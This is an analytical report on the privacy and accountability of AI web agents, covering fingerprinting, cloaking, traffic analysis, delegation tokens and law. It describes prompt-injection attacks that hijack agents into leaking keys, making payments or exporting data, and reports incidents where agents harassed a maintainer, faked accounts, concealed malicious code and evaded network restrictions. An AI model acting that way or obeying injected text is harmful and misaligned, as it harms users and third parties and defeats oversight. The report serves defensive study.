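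Neither requirement would stop a determined attacker. Collecting all the main data took about three days and cost $2,890 in model fees, and retraining took about three seconds. Short visits give more protection, because the average score was only 0.27 after ten recorded events, compared with 0.72 after a hundred. An agent that only checks a museum's opening hours may leave before the site has recorded enough events to reveal much.

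The classifier relied mostly on timing, so the team tried adding random pauses between actions. The scores fell sharply, then largely recovered once the team retrained the classifier on visits with pauses. The retrained classifier relied more on features such as where the agents clicked and which keys they used. Telling the agents to follow a fixed browsing procedure had a similar result. In a test with four models, it cut the score from 0.92 to 0.44, and retraining raised it to 0.96.

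### Why the model's name helps an attacker

A website learns very little about a user from the name of a popular model, because millions of people may use the same one. The name is more useful to someone who wants to hijack the agent. Hidden text that takes over one model may have no effect on another, so an attacker who doesn't know the model has to try many versions and risks being noticed each time. An attacker who knows the model can pick text that has already worked on it and show that text only to agents that use it, so a security researcher who checked the page with a different model would find nothing wrong.

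Lugoloobi and colleagues also describe a way to run up the user's bill. A site could show an expensive model a confusing page that makes it reason at length, while showing other visitors the normal page. They didn't test either attack, and newer versions have since replaced several of the models they studied.

### Pages that only agents see

Cloaking is showing different visitors different versions of the same page. Dishonest sites have long used it to show search engine crawlers a page that ranks well and show people something else. A site that can recognise agents can show them a different version too, even if it can't tell which model they use.

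Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, built a test site that showed human visitors technical documentation for programmers. When the server recognised an agent, it sent the agent a request to prove its identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer, along with the command for finding the key. The attack worked on Cursor, a coding agent, with each of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The test covered one page and one agent, with models from 2025, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed today.

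The AI security company SPLX ran simpler tests, in which a site served a different page to known AI services. The Hacker News (2025) calls the check "trivial", since the site only has to read the User-Agent header. An assistant that trusts such a page can pass on false information about a product or a person, and its user won't find the source of the error by opening the same address in a browser.

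Researchers have found hostile text aimed at agents on live sites, but their findings don't establish cloaking. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) scanned 217 million web responses and found 7,959 sites that sent headers aimed at AI agents. Most were not attacks, and only 30 included prompt injection attempts. The responses came from Common Crawl, an archive of what sites sent to one crawler, so the scan couldn't compare them with what a person would have received. Browsers also don't display headers, so a site can hide text there without recognising agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments, but it doesn't say that the sites sent the text only to agents.

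Kang and colleagues list misleading content and CAPTCHAs among the countermeasures that sites already use against bots they detect. A publisher might serve false information to spoil a scraper's data, but if it mistook a personal agent for a scraper, the agent's user would get that false information.

Sites could also use cloaking to show agents different prices. A hotel could list the same room at €140 for people and €160 for agents. None of the tests and scans above checked for this, so they provide no evidence that sites do it. A user could compare the agent's price with the one in their own browser, but prices also change for other reasons, and few people would check every time.

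When an agent declares itself, a site can cloak more easily because it no longer has to guess which visitors are agents. Zychlinski lists companies' public descriptions of their agents among the things that reveal agents, and recommends that agents vary their fingerprints to blend in with people. The risk of cloaking is one of the better arguments for agents not declaring themselves, but withholding the declaration protects local agents more than cloud agents, which sites can often recognise anyway.

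### What someone watching the connection can tell

An eavesdropper's view depends on where the agent runs. The user's own connection carries all of a local agent's web traffic, but only the conversation with the operator if the agent runs in the cloud.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied something close to the cloud case in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*. They recorded encrypted traffic between a browser and 50 popular GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people build for specific jobs, such as drawing diagrams or searching research papers. These GPTs run on OpenAI's servers and can use tools, but they don't click through websites for a user.

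The team's system, AgentPrint, divides each conversation into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes that travel in each direction. Different tasks produce different patterns. When a GPT makes an image, for example, a short text description arrives first, followed after a wait by a large burst of data. A neural network trained on these patterns identified which of the 50 GPTs someone was using with an F1 score of 0.87. Adding conversations with 166 unfamiliar GPTs lowered the score to 0.85.

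The researchers then tried to infer people's occupations from the GPTs they used, reasoning that a programmer and a doctor would choose different ones. They sorted occupations into 12 groups and counted a prediction as correct if the right group was among the top three guesses. Three random guesses would include the right group a quarter of the time.

| Users | Right group among top three guesses |
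|---|---|
| 3,306 simulated users in occupations more exposed to language models | 73.9% |
| 5,538 simulated users across all 923 occupations | 58.9% |
| 49 real people | 69.1% |

The real people told the researchers which GPTs they preferred, but the researchers didn't record their traffic. The study therefore didn't test the whole attack, inferring a real person's occupation from their encrypted traffic. The researchers also assumed that people talk to only one GPT at a time.

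Local agents can expose more about their users. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard et al., 2025) studies agents that typically read 70 to 140 sites to answer a question. The Client Hello usually includes the site's name in readable form, so an eavesdropper can list the sites an agent visits and the time of each visit. The researchers gave a language model such lists and a few worked examples, and asked it to reconstruct the user's question.

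The attack recovered "over 73%" of the questions' function and subject area. This figure reflects another model's grades of how similar each reconstruction was to the original, not the share of questions recovered. GPT Researcher was the most revealing agent, with average grades of 0.77 for the purpose of the question and 0.74 for the kind of source it called for, but only 0.52 for the specific subject. An eavesdropper might learn that someone was comparing treatments for an illness without learning which illness. For Browser Use, which gathered less material, the average grade for purpose was 0.54.

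The same team simulated a week of questions from invented people and recovered up to 19 of 32 personal traits, which can include age and political views. Hiding 40 percent of the visits didn't stop the attacks. Changing how the agents browsed, for example by sending decoy questions or relying on fewer sites, made the attacks 29 percent less effective on average. The attacks assume that the user has no VPN and that the names of the sites are unencrypted. With a VPN, the VPN company could run them instead of the broadband provider. They work best on agents doing research. An agent that visits one airline's site to book a flight reveals little more than a person would by doing the same.

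Agents can also help eavesdroppers train classifiers. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent plays an invented person and another carries out that person's browsing on real websites. This lets an attacker collect labelled traffic without recruiting volunteers. The attacker could then use the trained classifier on people who have never used an agent.

A declaration makes almost no difference to this observer, because it travels inside the encrypted request.

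### When several sites combine their records

Flanagan worries most about what services could learn together. Someone who looks at several airline websites reveals an interest in travelling. If the same person asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out, the request also reveals their purpose, their constraints and which decisions they are willing to hand over.

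No one involved in a person's trip to a job interview needs to know everything about it. The airline may need to know about the traveler's medical condition, and the company holding the interview needs to know when the traveler arrives. Flanagan worries that new ways of passing an agent's instructions and authority between services could let someone combine these details. Software can be identified without identifying its user, but the information that services exchange to trust an agent could be used to identify the user too.

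This argument concerns systems still being designed, and it comes without measurements. The shopping experiments by Roh and colleagues support part of it because they show agents turning private background into visible actions, but each visit stayed on one site.

Linkability is the ability to tell that two visits, to the same site or to different ones, came from the same user. It requires something that stays the same between visits, such as an email address, a tracking cookie, a home IP address or an unusual set of browser settings. Cloudflare's Hashed User ID could also link visits if different sites received the same code. Anonymous credentials avoid adding another identifier like these, but they don't remove the existing ones.

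### When an agent hides its user and when it exposes them

An agent hides its user best when many other people share the user's recorded traits. Suppose a data broker has records on a million people and wants to know who made a particular visit to a pharmacy's website. If a fraction p of those people share the trait the pharmacy recorded, about 1,000,000 × p candidates remain.

Among a million people, identifying a popular cloud agent used by one person in 20 leaves 50,000 candidates. Identifying a little-known open-source agent used by one in 100,000 leaves ten. If that agent also reports a time zone that only a tenth of people share, and the two traits are unrelated, one candidate remains. Privacy researchers often measure this narrowing in bits, where a trait shared by a fraction p of people reveals −log₂ p bits. The popular agent reveals 4.3 bits and the rare one 16.6, while singling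 out one person in a million takes about 20.

A cloud agent can therefore improve its user's privacy. The pharmacy never sees the user's home IP address, fonts or typing rhythm. The oddities that identified ChatGPT Agent in the Davis tests came from the service's machine, not from a user's laptop.

The protection a cloud agent gives its user disappears once the agent logs in or gives a name and delivery address. It can also weaken if each user has a separate virtual machine, as with Muse, because cookies saved on that machine could link one person's visits. The operator can see every errand, including ones that no single site could connect. Someone who sends a cloud agent to a pharmacy, a bank and a job site therefore gives the operator a fairly complete picture, even though much stays hidden from the three sites.

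A local agent in a personal browser hides almost nothing about the user, so a site that already recognises them will still do so when the agent is browsing. The agent's habits also give trackers one more trait to use. If only a few customers in a town use Claude for Chrome, that trait could help a tracker that has lost its cookies recognise the same person again. The agent does protect privacy slightly, because its typing and pointer movements replace the user's own, which a site might otherwise use to recognise them.

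Users with rare set-ups are the easiest to single out. Someone who writes their own harness and runs it at home may have a fingerprint that no one else shares, even if they chose to run it locally for privacy.

### Declaration against silence

An agent that declares itself may protect its user's privacy at least as well as one that stays silent. If every Muse user's requests carry the same signature, a site learns from it only that the visitor is one of Muse's millions of users. A site that accepts the signature also has less reason to check the visitor's fonts and track its mouse pointer to find out whether the visitor is software.

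When agents don't identify themselves, it also affects people who don't use them, because a site looking for those agents has to examine every visitor. If agents make one visit in a hundred, 99 percent of the visits the site examines are by people. When someone hands a shopping session to an agent partway through, the detection script has already recorded that person's own movements.

This argument assumes that sites will fingerprint less when agents declare themselves, but they may not. A shop would still want to prevent fraud and sell advertising. Even Google tells sites to check IP addresses as well as its agents' signatures. A site could easily collect both the declaration and the fingerprint, which would leave the user worse off than before.

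A declaration is also private only if many people use the same one. Muse's signatures contain the operator's address, which millions of people share. If someone signs under their own domain, the address identifies them, and any two sites could match their visits by comparing addresses. They may be better off not signing, or signing through a service with many users.

The studies above don't settle which effect is larger, because none compared the same users' errands with and without a declaration. They measured what sites or eavesdroppers can infer from agents' behaviour. For now, a shared declaration looks better for people who use a popular cloud agent, because sites can usually detect those agents anyway. With a local agent, a declaration gives the site one more fact about a user it can already identify, and the user gains little privacy unless the site agrees to collect less in return.

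### What data-protection law says about fingerprinting

The European Union's ePrivacy Directive, best known for cookie banners, requires a site to get consent before it stores information on a user's device or reads information from it. Consent isn't required for transmitting a message or for what is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has asked for. European regulators have said since 2014 that the rule covers device fingerprinting as well as cookies. Britain kept a similar rule after leaving the EU.

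A script that reads a visitor's fonts to build an advertising profile therefore needs consent. A script that protects an account while its owner logs in is more likely to qualify for the exception. It is less clear how far the rule applies to details that a browser sends with every request, such as its headers.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever the information relates to an identifiable person, even if the site doesn't know their name. If a shop adds the label "uses Muse" to a customer's account, the label is personal data, so the shop needs a legal basis for using it and may not keep more data than its purpose requires. The label isn't personal data when it's only counted in a traffic total. Preventing fraud and securing a network are legitimate interests under the GDPR and can justify some bot detection without consent, but they don't override the separate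 rule about reading from a device.

Stricter rules apply to sensitive information such as health data. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription. The same reasoning might cover a record of an agent's search for glucose test strips, if the shop can tie it to a customer.

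California's privacy law counts a fingerprint as personal information if it can be used to recognise a person or device over time. Residents can tell businesses not to sell or share such information, but the law doesn't generally require consent first.

These rules were written for people using their own devices, so they are hard to apply to agents. The ePrivacy Directive protects the user's equipment, which plainly includes a laptop running Claude for Chrome. It is less clear whether a server that an operator rents to run a cloud agent counts, though the GDPR would still protect personal data collected when that agent visits a site. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the directive's device rule into the GDPR where personal data is involved, with a new exception for security.

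An agent may click "accept all" on a cookie banner because that is the quickest way to the page. Under the GDPR, consent has to be an informed and specific choice by the person concerned, and a user who only asked for a flight has probably never seen the banner. A site that relies on that click to justify fingerprinting may therefore not have valid consent, and if it doesn't detect that an agent clicked, it has no reason to ask again.

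## Tracing an agent's action to someone who can answer for it

Attribution means linking an action to the agent, operator or user responsible for it. If an agent buys a €380 ticket for someone who set a limit of €200, the traveller, the airline or the agent's operator has to bear the loss, and each will want evidence of what happened. A site can often tell which account placed an order, but usually not what the account holder asked for.

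### From the ticket back to the instruction

To get from a purchase to the instruction behind it, an investigator needs records from several companies.

| Link | Record that supports it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Order to session | Server log, login, IP address, payment | Airline |
| Session to software | Signature, declaration or fingerprint | Airline, or the company that protects its site |
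| Software to operator | Key directory, domain registration, server rental | Operator, domain registrar, hosting company |
| Operator to user | Agent account, billing details, list of sessions | Operator |
| User to instruction | Conversation with the agent, approvals | Operator, or the user if they run the agent themselves |

An airline can skip some of these links because its customer logged in and gave a name. It can trace the order to the account without knowing that an agent was involved. But Loosemore warns that a valid session is evidence that someone controlled the account and doesn't prove that a person performed the action. On a site without logins, such as a forum that accepts anonymous posts, the user may be traceable only through the operator.

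### One disputed ticket, four explanations

Suppose the traveller in Lyon tells the bank that they never agreed to the €380 non-refundable fare. The airline has a valid login and a card that worked, which fits at least four explanations:

- The traveller made a mistake and typed a limit of €400 instead of €200.
- The agent made a mistake. It saw "€190 each way" and took that for the total.
- A web page hijacked the agent. A travel blog contained hidden text telling AI systems to book this fare, which earns the blogger a commission.
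- A thief used the account.

The airline's records may not distinguish these cases. An unfamiliar passenger name might suggest a thief, but people often book flights for others. Three facts from outside those records would usually settle the question.

| Explanation | Did the instruction allow the purchase? | Did the agent read text telling it to buy? | Did the instruction come from the traveller? |
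|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller's mistake | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent's mistake | No | No | Yes |
| Hijacked agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thief | Only if the thief wrote it | No | No |

The only visible difference between an agent's mistake and a hijacking by text on a web page is what the agent read, so the operator has to keep the text it gave the model. A screenshot may not be enough, since it doesn't show hidden text. Revisiting the page may not help either, because its owner can remove the text or show it only to agents.

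A thief who stole the airline password and used an ordinary browser would leave no matching session in the operator's records. If the thief got into the traveller's agent account instead, the operator would have an instruction that looks genuine and would need to check which device it came from.

Real disputes will often be less clear. If the traveller only asked for "a cheap flight", nobody can be certain whether €380 was the traveller's mistake or the agent's. The operator also holds most of the evidence, and it may have to pay if that evidence shows its agent was at fault.

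### Putting the permission in a token

In the Lyon example, the €200 limit exists only in a conversation between the traveller and the agent. A delegation record is a signed statement of who authorised which agent to do what, and until when. It would let the airline check the limit.

Many agents use their user's access. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) gives the example of an employee's agent that has access to the customer database. A web page hijacks the agent into exporting the customer list. The security log shows the employee running a legitimate export at 2 a.m., with nothing to indicate that a machine did it unattended.

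OAuth, the system behind many "Log in with" buttons, lets the agent act for the traveller without needing their password. The traveller logs in to the airline and approves what the agent is asking to do, and the airline issues the agent a token to present with its requests. An ordinary OAuth token can identify the application as well as the user, but the systems that receive it don't necessarily log both.

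An extension called token exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in January 2020, has a standard place for both identities. The agent's software sends the airline's login server one token that represents the traveller and another that represents the agent, and the server returns a new token that combines them. A separate extension, RFC 9396, allows for detailed permissions. With both, the contents of a token might look like this (the field names inside `authorization_details`, apart from `type`, are invented):

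```
{
  "iss": "https://login.airline.example",
  "aud": "https://booking.airline.example",
  "sub": "customer-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "https://agent.example" },
  "exp": 1796119200,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "flight_booking",
    "destination": "LIS",
    "max_total": "200.00 EUR",
    "max_bookings": 1
  }]
}
```

Here `sub` is the traveller's account, `act` is the agent acting for it, and `aud` is the service that should accept the token. The permission ends at 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, the time in `exp`. The login server named in `iss` signs the contents, so the agent can't raise its own limit.

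With this token, the booking system would refuse the €380 fare, whether the agent had misread the price or a web page had hijacked it. If the traveller had approved a limit of €400, the airline would have a record of that too. But a hijacked agent could still buy a €190 ticket for the wrong day, because the token doesn't specify a date. The token's reliability also depends on the security of the login, since a thief with the traveller's airline password could approve a token for their own agent.

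This helps only if the site offers agents this kind of access. An agent that clicks through ordinary pages usually relies on cookies from a normal login. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer replying to a proposal on an IETF mailing list, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which one step uses cookies, API keys or a site's own session tokens. Those cases include most of what a local agent does in its user's browser.

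### When the agent hires another agent

The OAuth working group is reconsidering some of its old assumptions. According to Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, the group held a series of online meetings in September on topics including software that acts with less direct human involvement. Flanagan cautions that the proposals are at different stages and that discussing one doesn't make it a standard. Another group, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments), works on how a running program proves which program it is. OAuth can record what the traveller allowed, and WIMSE's credentials could help show that the program presenting the token is the one the traveller authorised.

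Both jobs get harder when several companies are involved. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault, so they don't know whom to ask for a refund.

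One safeguard is to let each agent pass on no more authority than it received. If the traveller allows €200, the booking agency's agent could pass on a limit of €200 or less. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an individual draft from August, points out that with existing tokens, often only the issuer's own policy enforces this rule, so the airline can't check it from the token. RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier agents in the chain, but only for information, and tells services not to consider them when deciding whether to grant access. The airline may also have no agreement with the company that issued the original permission, and so no particular reason to trust its signature.

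Kühlewind and Birkholz want each participant to record its own part. The user's software records the request and any approvals, each agent records its actions and what it delegated, and the airline records the result. A shared identifier travels with the requests so that an auditor can combine the records afterwards. Suppose the user asked for a cheap flight, the user's agent passed on "economy, under €200", and the booking agency's agent asked the airline for business class. The records would indicate that the agency's agent made the error.

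This works only if the records are accurate. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that an agent's own log isn't enough to give outsiders proof the operator can't later deny. They suggest storing the records separately from the agent, with optional cryptographic evidence of where each record came from and a log that makes the record's existence hard to deny. In a less demanding version, each agent's operator stores the records, which means trusting the operator more. The design is for investigating after the event, so it wouldn't have stopped the booking.

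A shared identifier also connects the user's dealings across several companies, which is the kind of link Flanagan worries about. A new identifier for each task would limit this linking, but the companies involved in a task could still match their records.

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a proposal to standardise this work. In May, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session that could lead to a working group. The request lists existing standards that the work could build on and describes a common data model for the records as the main new part. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but AUDIT got a session at IETF 127 in November. The agenda included talks on uses for consumers, companies setting up cloud services, and records of spoken and written conversations.

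### What the agent signs and what the cardholder approves

Card networks already have rules about who pays for a disputed charge, so they have good reason to want evidence of what an agent's user agreed to. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, which describes the company's work with Visa and Mastercard, lists three things a merchant needs to know: whether the visitor is an approved shopping agent or a malicious bot, whether the customer it represents is new or returning, and whether that customer gave instructions the merchant should respect.

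Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on Web Bot Auth. According to Cloudflare's *Agentic Commerce*, agents sign every request with an HTTP Message Signature, and users enrol their cards, set up passkeys and approve individual transactions. At checkout, the agent can also send signed details about the customer and the payment.

| Item | Who signs it | What it tells the merchant or card network |
|---|---|---|
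| Site, page, time limit, one-time value, and a tag for browsing or paying | Agent | A recognised agent made this request to this site |
| Customer details | Agent | Which customer the agent says it is acting for |
| Payment details | Agent | Which card or payment credential goes with this purchase |
| Approval with a passkey | User's device | Someone who could unlock the device approved |

The one-time value also appears in the customer and payment details, so nobody can attach them to a different request.

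Cloudflare (2025) announced that merchants could use the protocol to determine an agent's "identity and intent". Intent here largely means whether the agent is there to browse or pay, and the airline can't learn from it whether the traveller asked for a refundable fare.

The passkey approval is the best evidence of what the traveller wanted. A passkey is a private key that a phone or laptop uses only after its owner unlocks it, typically with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. An agent can open the approval screen, but it can't supply a fingerprint. A traveller who approved "€380, non-refundable" will find it hard to blame the agent. The complaint is much stronger if there is no approval on file. However, the approval is useful only if it shows the final price, and some people will approve without reading it.

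The protocol depends on agents taking part. A local agent that types the card number into the airline's ordinary form leaves the same evidence as a customer who types it there.

### Blocking one customer behind a shared agent

A site may also want to block one customer whose agent keeps causing trouble, without turning away everyone else who uses the same agent.

Becker's position paper for Cloudflare sets out a four-level scale of user identity. A scale makes sense because some information about a user is useful to a site even without the user's name. To enforce a ban, for instance, a site only needs to recognize a visitor it has already blocked. The paper also announced a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation, and Rijo reports that its members are unnamed.

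Cloudflare's Hashed User ID can link activity to an account when a visitor logs in. A hash function always turns the same text into the same code, and nobody can practically reverse it. Lee explains in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that Cloudflare hashes whatever the visitor enters in the site's username field, and doesn't log or store the username. The site owner can then see that an account is unusually active or has logged in from several countries in a day, and can block it.

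If the flat-hunter's agent logs in to the lettings site with the same account in all three hundred sessions, every session has the same code, and the site can limit them together. If it opens a new account each time, every session has a different code. If it doesn't log in, there is no code, because there is no username to hash.

The code comes from the site's own login, so it doesn't depend on the agent declaring itself. The site sees the same code whether the agent logs in, the flat-hunter logs in by hand, or a thief uses the password. Blocking the code therefore stops all three, and the site can't tell from the code alone which of them misbehaved.

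The code has to differ from site to site. Suppose Marie uses marie@example.fr at both a pharmacy and a job site, and both get the code 7f3a for her. A data broker that buys traffic records from the two sites could match her visits without ever seeing her email address. If the pharmacy's code is 7f3a and the job site's is c21e, the broker can't use the codes to match her visits.

One way to do this is to calculate the code as H(k, username), where H is a hash function and k is a different secret key for each site. Using the site's name as k isn't enough, because anyone with a list of leaked email addresses could hash each one with "pharmacy.example" and look for 7f3a in the results.

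Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)* describes the codes as unique to each zone, and Lee calls them "per-domain". This is broadly the right design, although neither explains how Cloudflare calculates the codes. The feature is optional, and in early access only large customers that buy Cloudflare's bot management could use it.

The privacy benefit is modest, because each site already has Marie's email address. If both sell their customer lists, the broker can match those instead. Cloudflare also handles her username at both sites, so she has to trust it not to connect them.

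In August, Cloudflare launched a separate identity service that gives users a permanent web address their agents can present to merchants, with an option to remain pseudonymous (Fortune, 2026). This raises the problem again, because the pharmacy and the job site could match Marie's visits if her agent presented the same address to both, even if the address didn't reveal her name.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

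In February 2026 an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had never used it. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python charting library, and reviews changes that other people propose. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, recounts that a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor performance improvement. After Shambaugh closed the proposal, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy.

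The account was fairly obviously an AI agent. Willison describes its proposal as clearly AI-generated and points out that the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on its profile suggested OpenClaw, which the agent does seem to have been running on. But people run OpenClaw on their own machines, so identifying the software didn't reveal who was operating the agent. Shambaugh wrote at the time that finding out whose computer such an agent is running on is impossible in practice.

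The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment", apologised to Shambaugh, and denied commissioning the post or reading it before the agent published it. According to Shambaugh's later account, the operator had run the agent on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

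Shambaugh therefore reached the operator only because the operator came forward, and didn't learn the operator's name. The operator's word is also almost the only evidence of what instructions the agent had. Shambaugh would have learned nothing new from an "AI agent" label. GitHub's account records might have helped more, since GitHub requires a person to accept responsibility for an automated account, but it doesn't publish that person's name.

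### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, could trace an agent's conduct in much more detail in July because it was running the agent itself. The institute was testing models' hacking skills with their safety filters off. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes its finding that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July. The institute knew of no real-world harm.

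In the most serious incident, which lasted 34.5 hours, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub and used fake accounts to make it look independently approved. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity, according to The Decoder. It also used Tor to get around GitHub's network restrictions.

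The maintainer would have seen a proposed change and several apparently separate people supporting it. The published accounts don't suggest that the maintainer could tell that one agent was behind them, let alone that a government institute was running it. Pinsent Masons quotes the institute as saying that a human maintainer "caught and refused to approve the malicious code". The maintainer could do that by reading the code, without knowing who had sent it. tbreak reports that GitHub then disabled the fake accounts.

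The institute could attribute the accounts to Mythos 5 because it knew which model it had given each task and had records from the test. It could also read summaries of the model's reasoning, but these are weaker evidence. A smaller model wrote the summaries, and The Record reports that at one point the smaller model appeared to refuse to continue because the plans involved social engineering and taking over accounts. The institute thought this supported the view that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive. Anthropic's own research has found that such reasoning logs are often inaccurate, so they are more useful as clues to why an agent did something than as proof of what it did.

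Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the institute had published its findings by early August. If it hadn't, the maintainer would have had little information for tracing the agent. A court could have ordered GitHub to hand over its records, but the IP addresses for any visits through Tor would have led only to Tor. Signing the agent's requests might not have helped either, because an agent that can run its own programs can send requests that its operator's software never signs.

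### Does accountability need a label at the site?

Someone harmed by an agent can sometimes find its user even if the agent carries no public label. Suppose a cloud agent posts false claims about a restaurant on a review site, and neither the agent nor its user gives a name. In the United States, the restaurant can sue an unknown defendant and ask the court to order the review site to disclose the IP address used for the post. A second order could require the hosting company to identify the operator renting the server, and a third could require the operator to identify the user whose session produced the post. English courts can make similar orders.

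Tracing an action through a chain of companies can work if every company has kept its records and is within reach of a court. A residential proxy adds another company, possibly abroad, that may have kept no records. Hardly anyone would go to court over a €380 ticket, because the lawyers would cost more than the fare.

For small losses, the airline mainly needs to know which operator to contact. It could learn this on the day of the purchase from agent.example's signature. The agent could also send a random reference number, different for each order, that only the operator can match to a session. The airline could quote the number in a complaint, and the operator could use it to look up the instruction the agent received and what the agent had read.

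When a user hosts an agent themselves, there may be no separate operator to ask for records. The agent's logs are on the user's computer, where the user can delete them. The company that provides the model may have some records, but not if the user runs a downloadable model at home. A broadband provider can still link a home IP address to a subscriber, so a court order may identify someone who hasn't hidden their connection.

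Requiring labels would do little to make self-hosted agents traceable. Someone who hides an agent behind Tor can also leave off the label, and the operators most likely to comply are established companies that a court could already reach. For self-hosted agents, a site has to rely on checks before the agent acts, such as requiring a verified phone number before a new account can propose code. That would also inconvenience human newcomers, and many open-source projects depend on them.

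## Whether the law requires an agent to identify itself

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the clearest legal test so far of what an agent's maker owes a website. Amazon sued partly because Perplexity's Comet assistant shopped in customers' accounts without identifying itself. In August 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Perplexity at an early stage of the case, but it didn't decide whether Comet should have identified itself.

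A duty to identify an agent could come from a website's terms of use or from AI disclosure laws. The main disclosure laws in the European Union and California protect people who might mistake software for a human. They don't require an agent to identify itself to a website's server.

### Amazon's complaint and the injunction

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's launch that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). After the launch, Amazon tried and failed to block the assistant by technical means. HaystackID, a legal technology company, adds that Amazon raised the matter with Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025. Amazon sued in a federal court in California on 4 November, four days after its cease-and-desist letter.

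Amazon alleged in its complaint that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, used Chrome's User-Agent string, and put customers' data at risk. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that a trespass using "code rather than a lockpick" was no less unlawful. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon treated the failure to disclose the agent as both computer fraud and a breach of its terms.

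Perplexity's Comet did send a user-agent string, although some summaries of the case describe Perplexity as declining to use one. The string didn't show that the customer had switched on the assistant. Amazon said it could have blocked the assistant if the string had identified it.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found "strong evidence" that the Comet browser had entered accounts without Amazon's authorisation and sent private account information to Perplexity, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, but she called the question close. Her order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they collected.

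The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers California and eight other western states, paused it in mid-March pending Perplexity's appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

### What the anti-hacking law covers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the anti-hacking law that Amazon relied on, carries criminal penalties and lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do, that it obtained information as a result, and that the loss came to at least $5,000 within a year. Protected computers include any used in interstate commerce, so an online shop's servers qualify.

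A visitor doesn't have to identify itself to comply with this law, and identifying itself doesn't guarantee compliance. In the leading precedent, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had given another company their Facebook passwords, and Facebook told the company to stop using them. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even when users have consented, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorised. Under that rule, identifying itself on every visit wouldn't have helped the company, because Facebook had already told it to stop.

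### The court's answer: the customer is the visitor

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit unanimously cancelled the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion addressed only the first element, access. The Supreme Court had defined access in *Van Buren v. United States* as entering a computer system or part of one. If Perplexity hadn't entered Amazon's computers, it didn't matter whether it had permission to.

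The judges first considered whether Perplexity's own computers had entered Amazon's. They found that the customer's browser requested pages from Amazon, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Perplexity's servers only exchanged screenshots and instructions with the assistant.

Amazon's stronger argument was that Perplexity gained access through the assistant, because Perplexity's servers sent it instructions at each stage. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser's autofill, which also acts for the user. The judges pointed out that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. They held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and that the customer is the one using it.

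That reasoning is more convincing about which computers communicate than about who controls the visit. A friend who directs a shopper by phone hasn't entered the shop, but the shopper decides whether to follow each direction. Comet's customer may not be watching when the assistant follows Perplexity's instructions. The court said only that receiving screenshots and sending instructions don't "by themselves" amount to access. It left open whether a developer with more control might be responsible.

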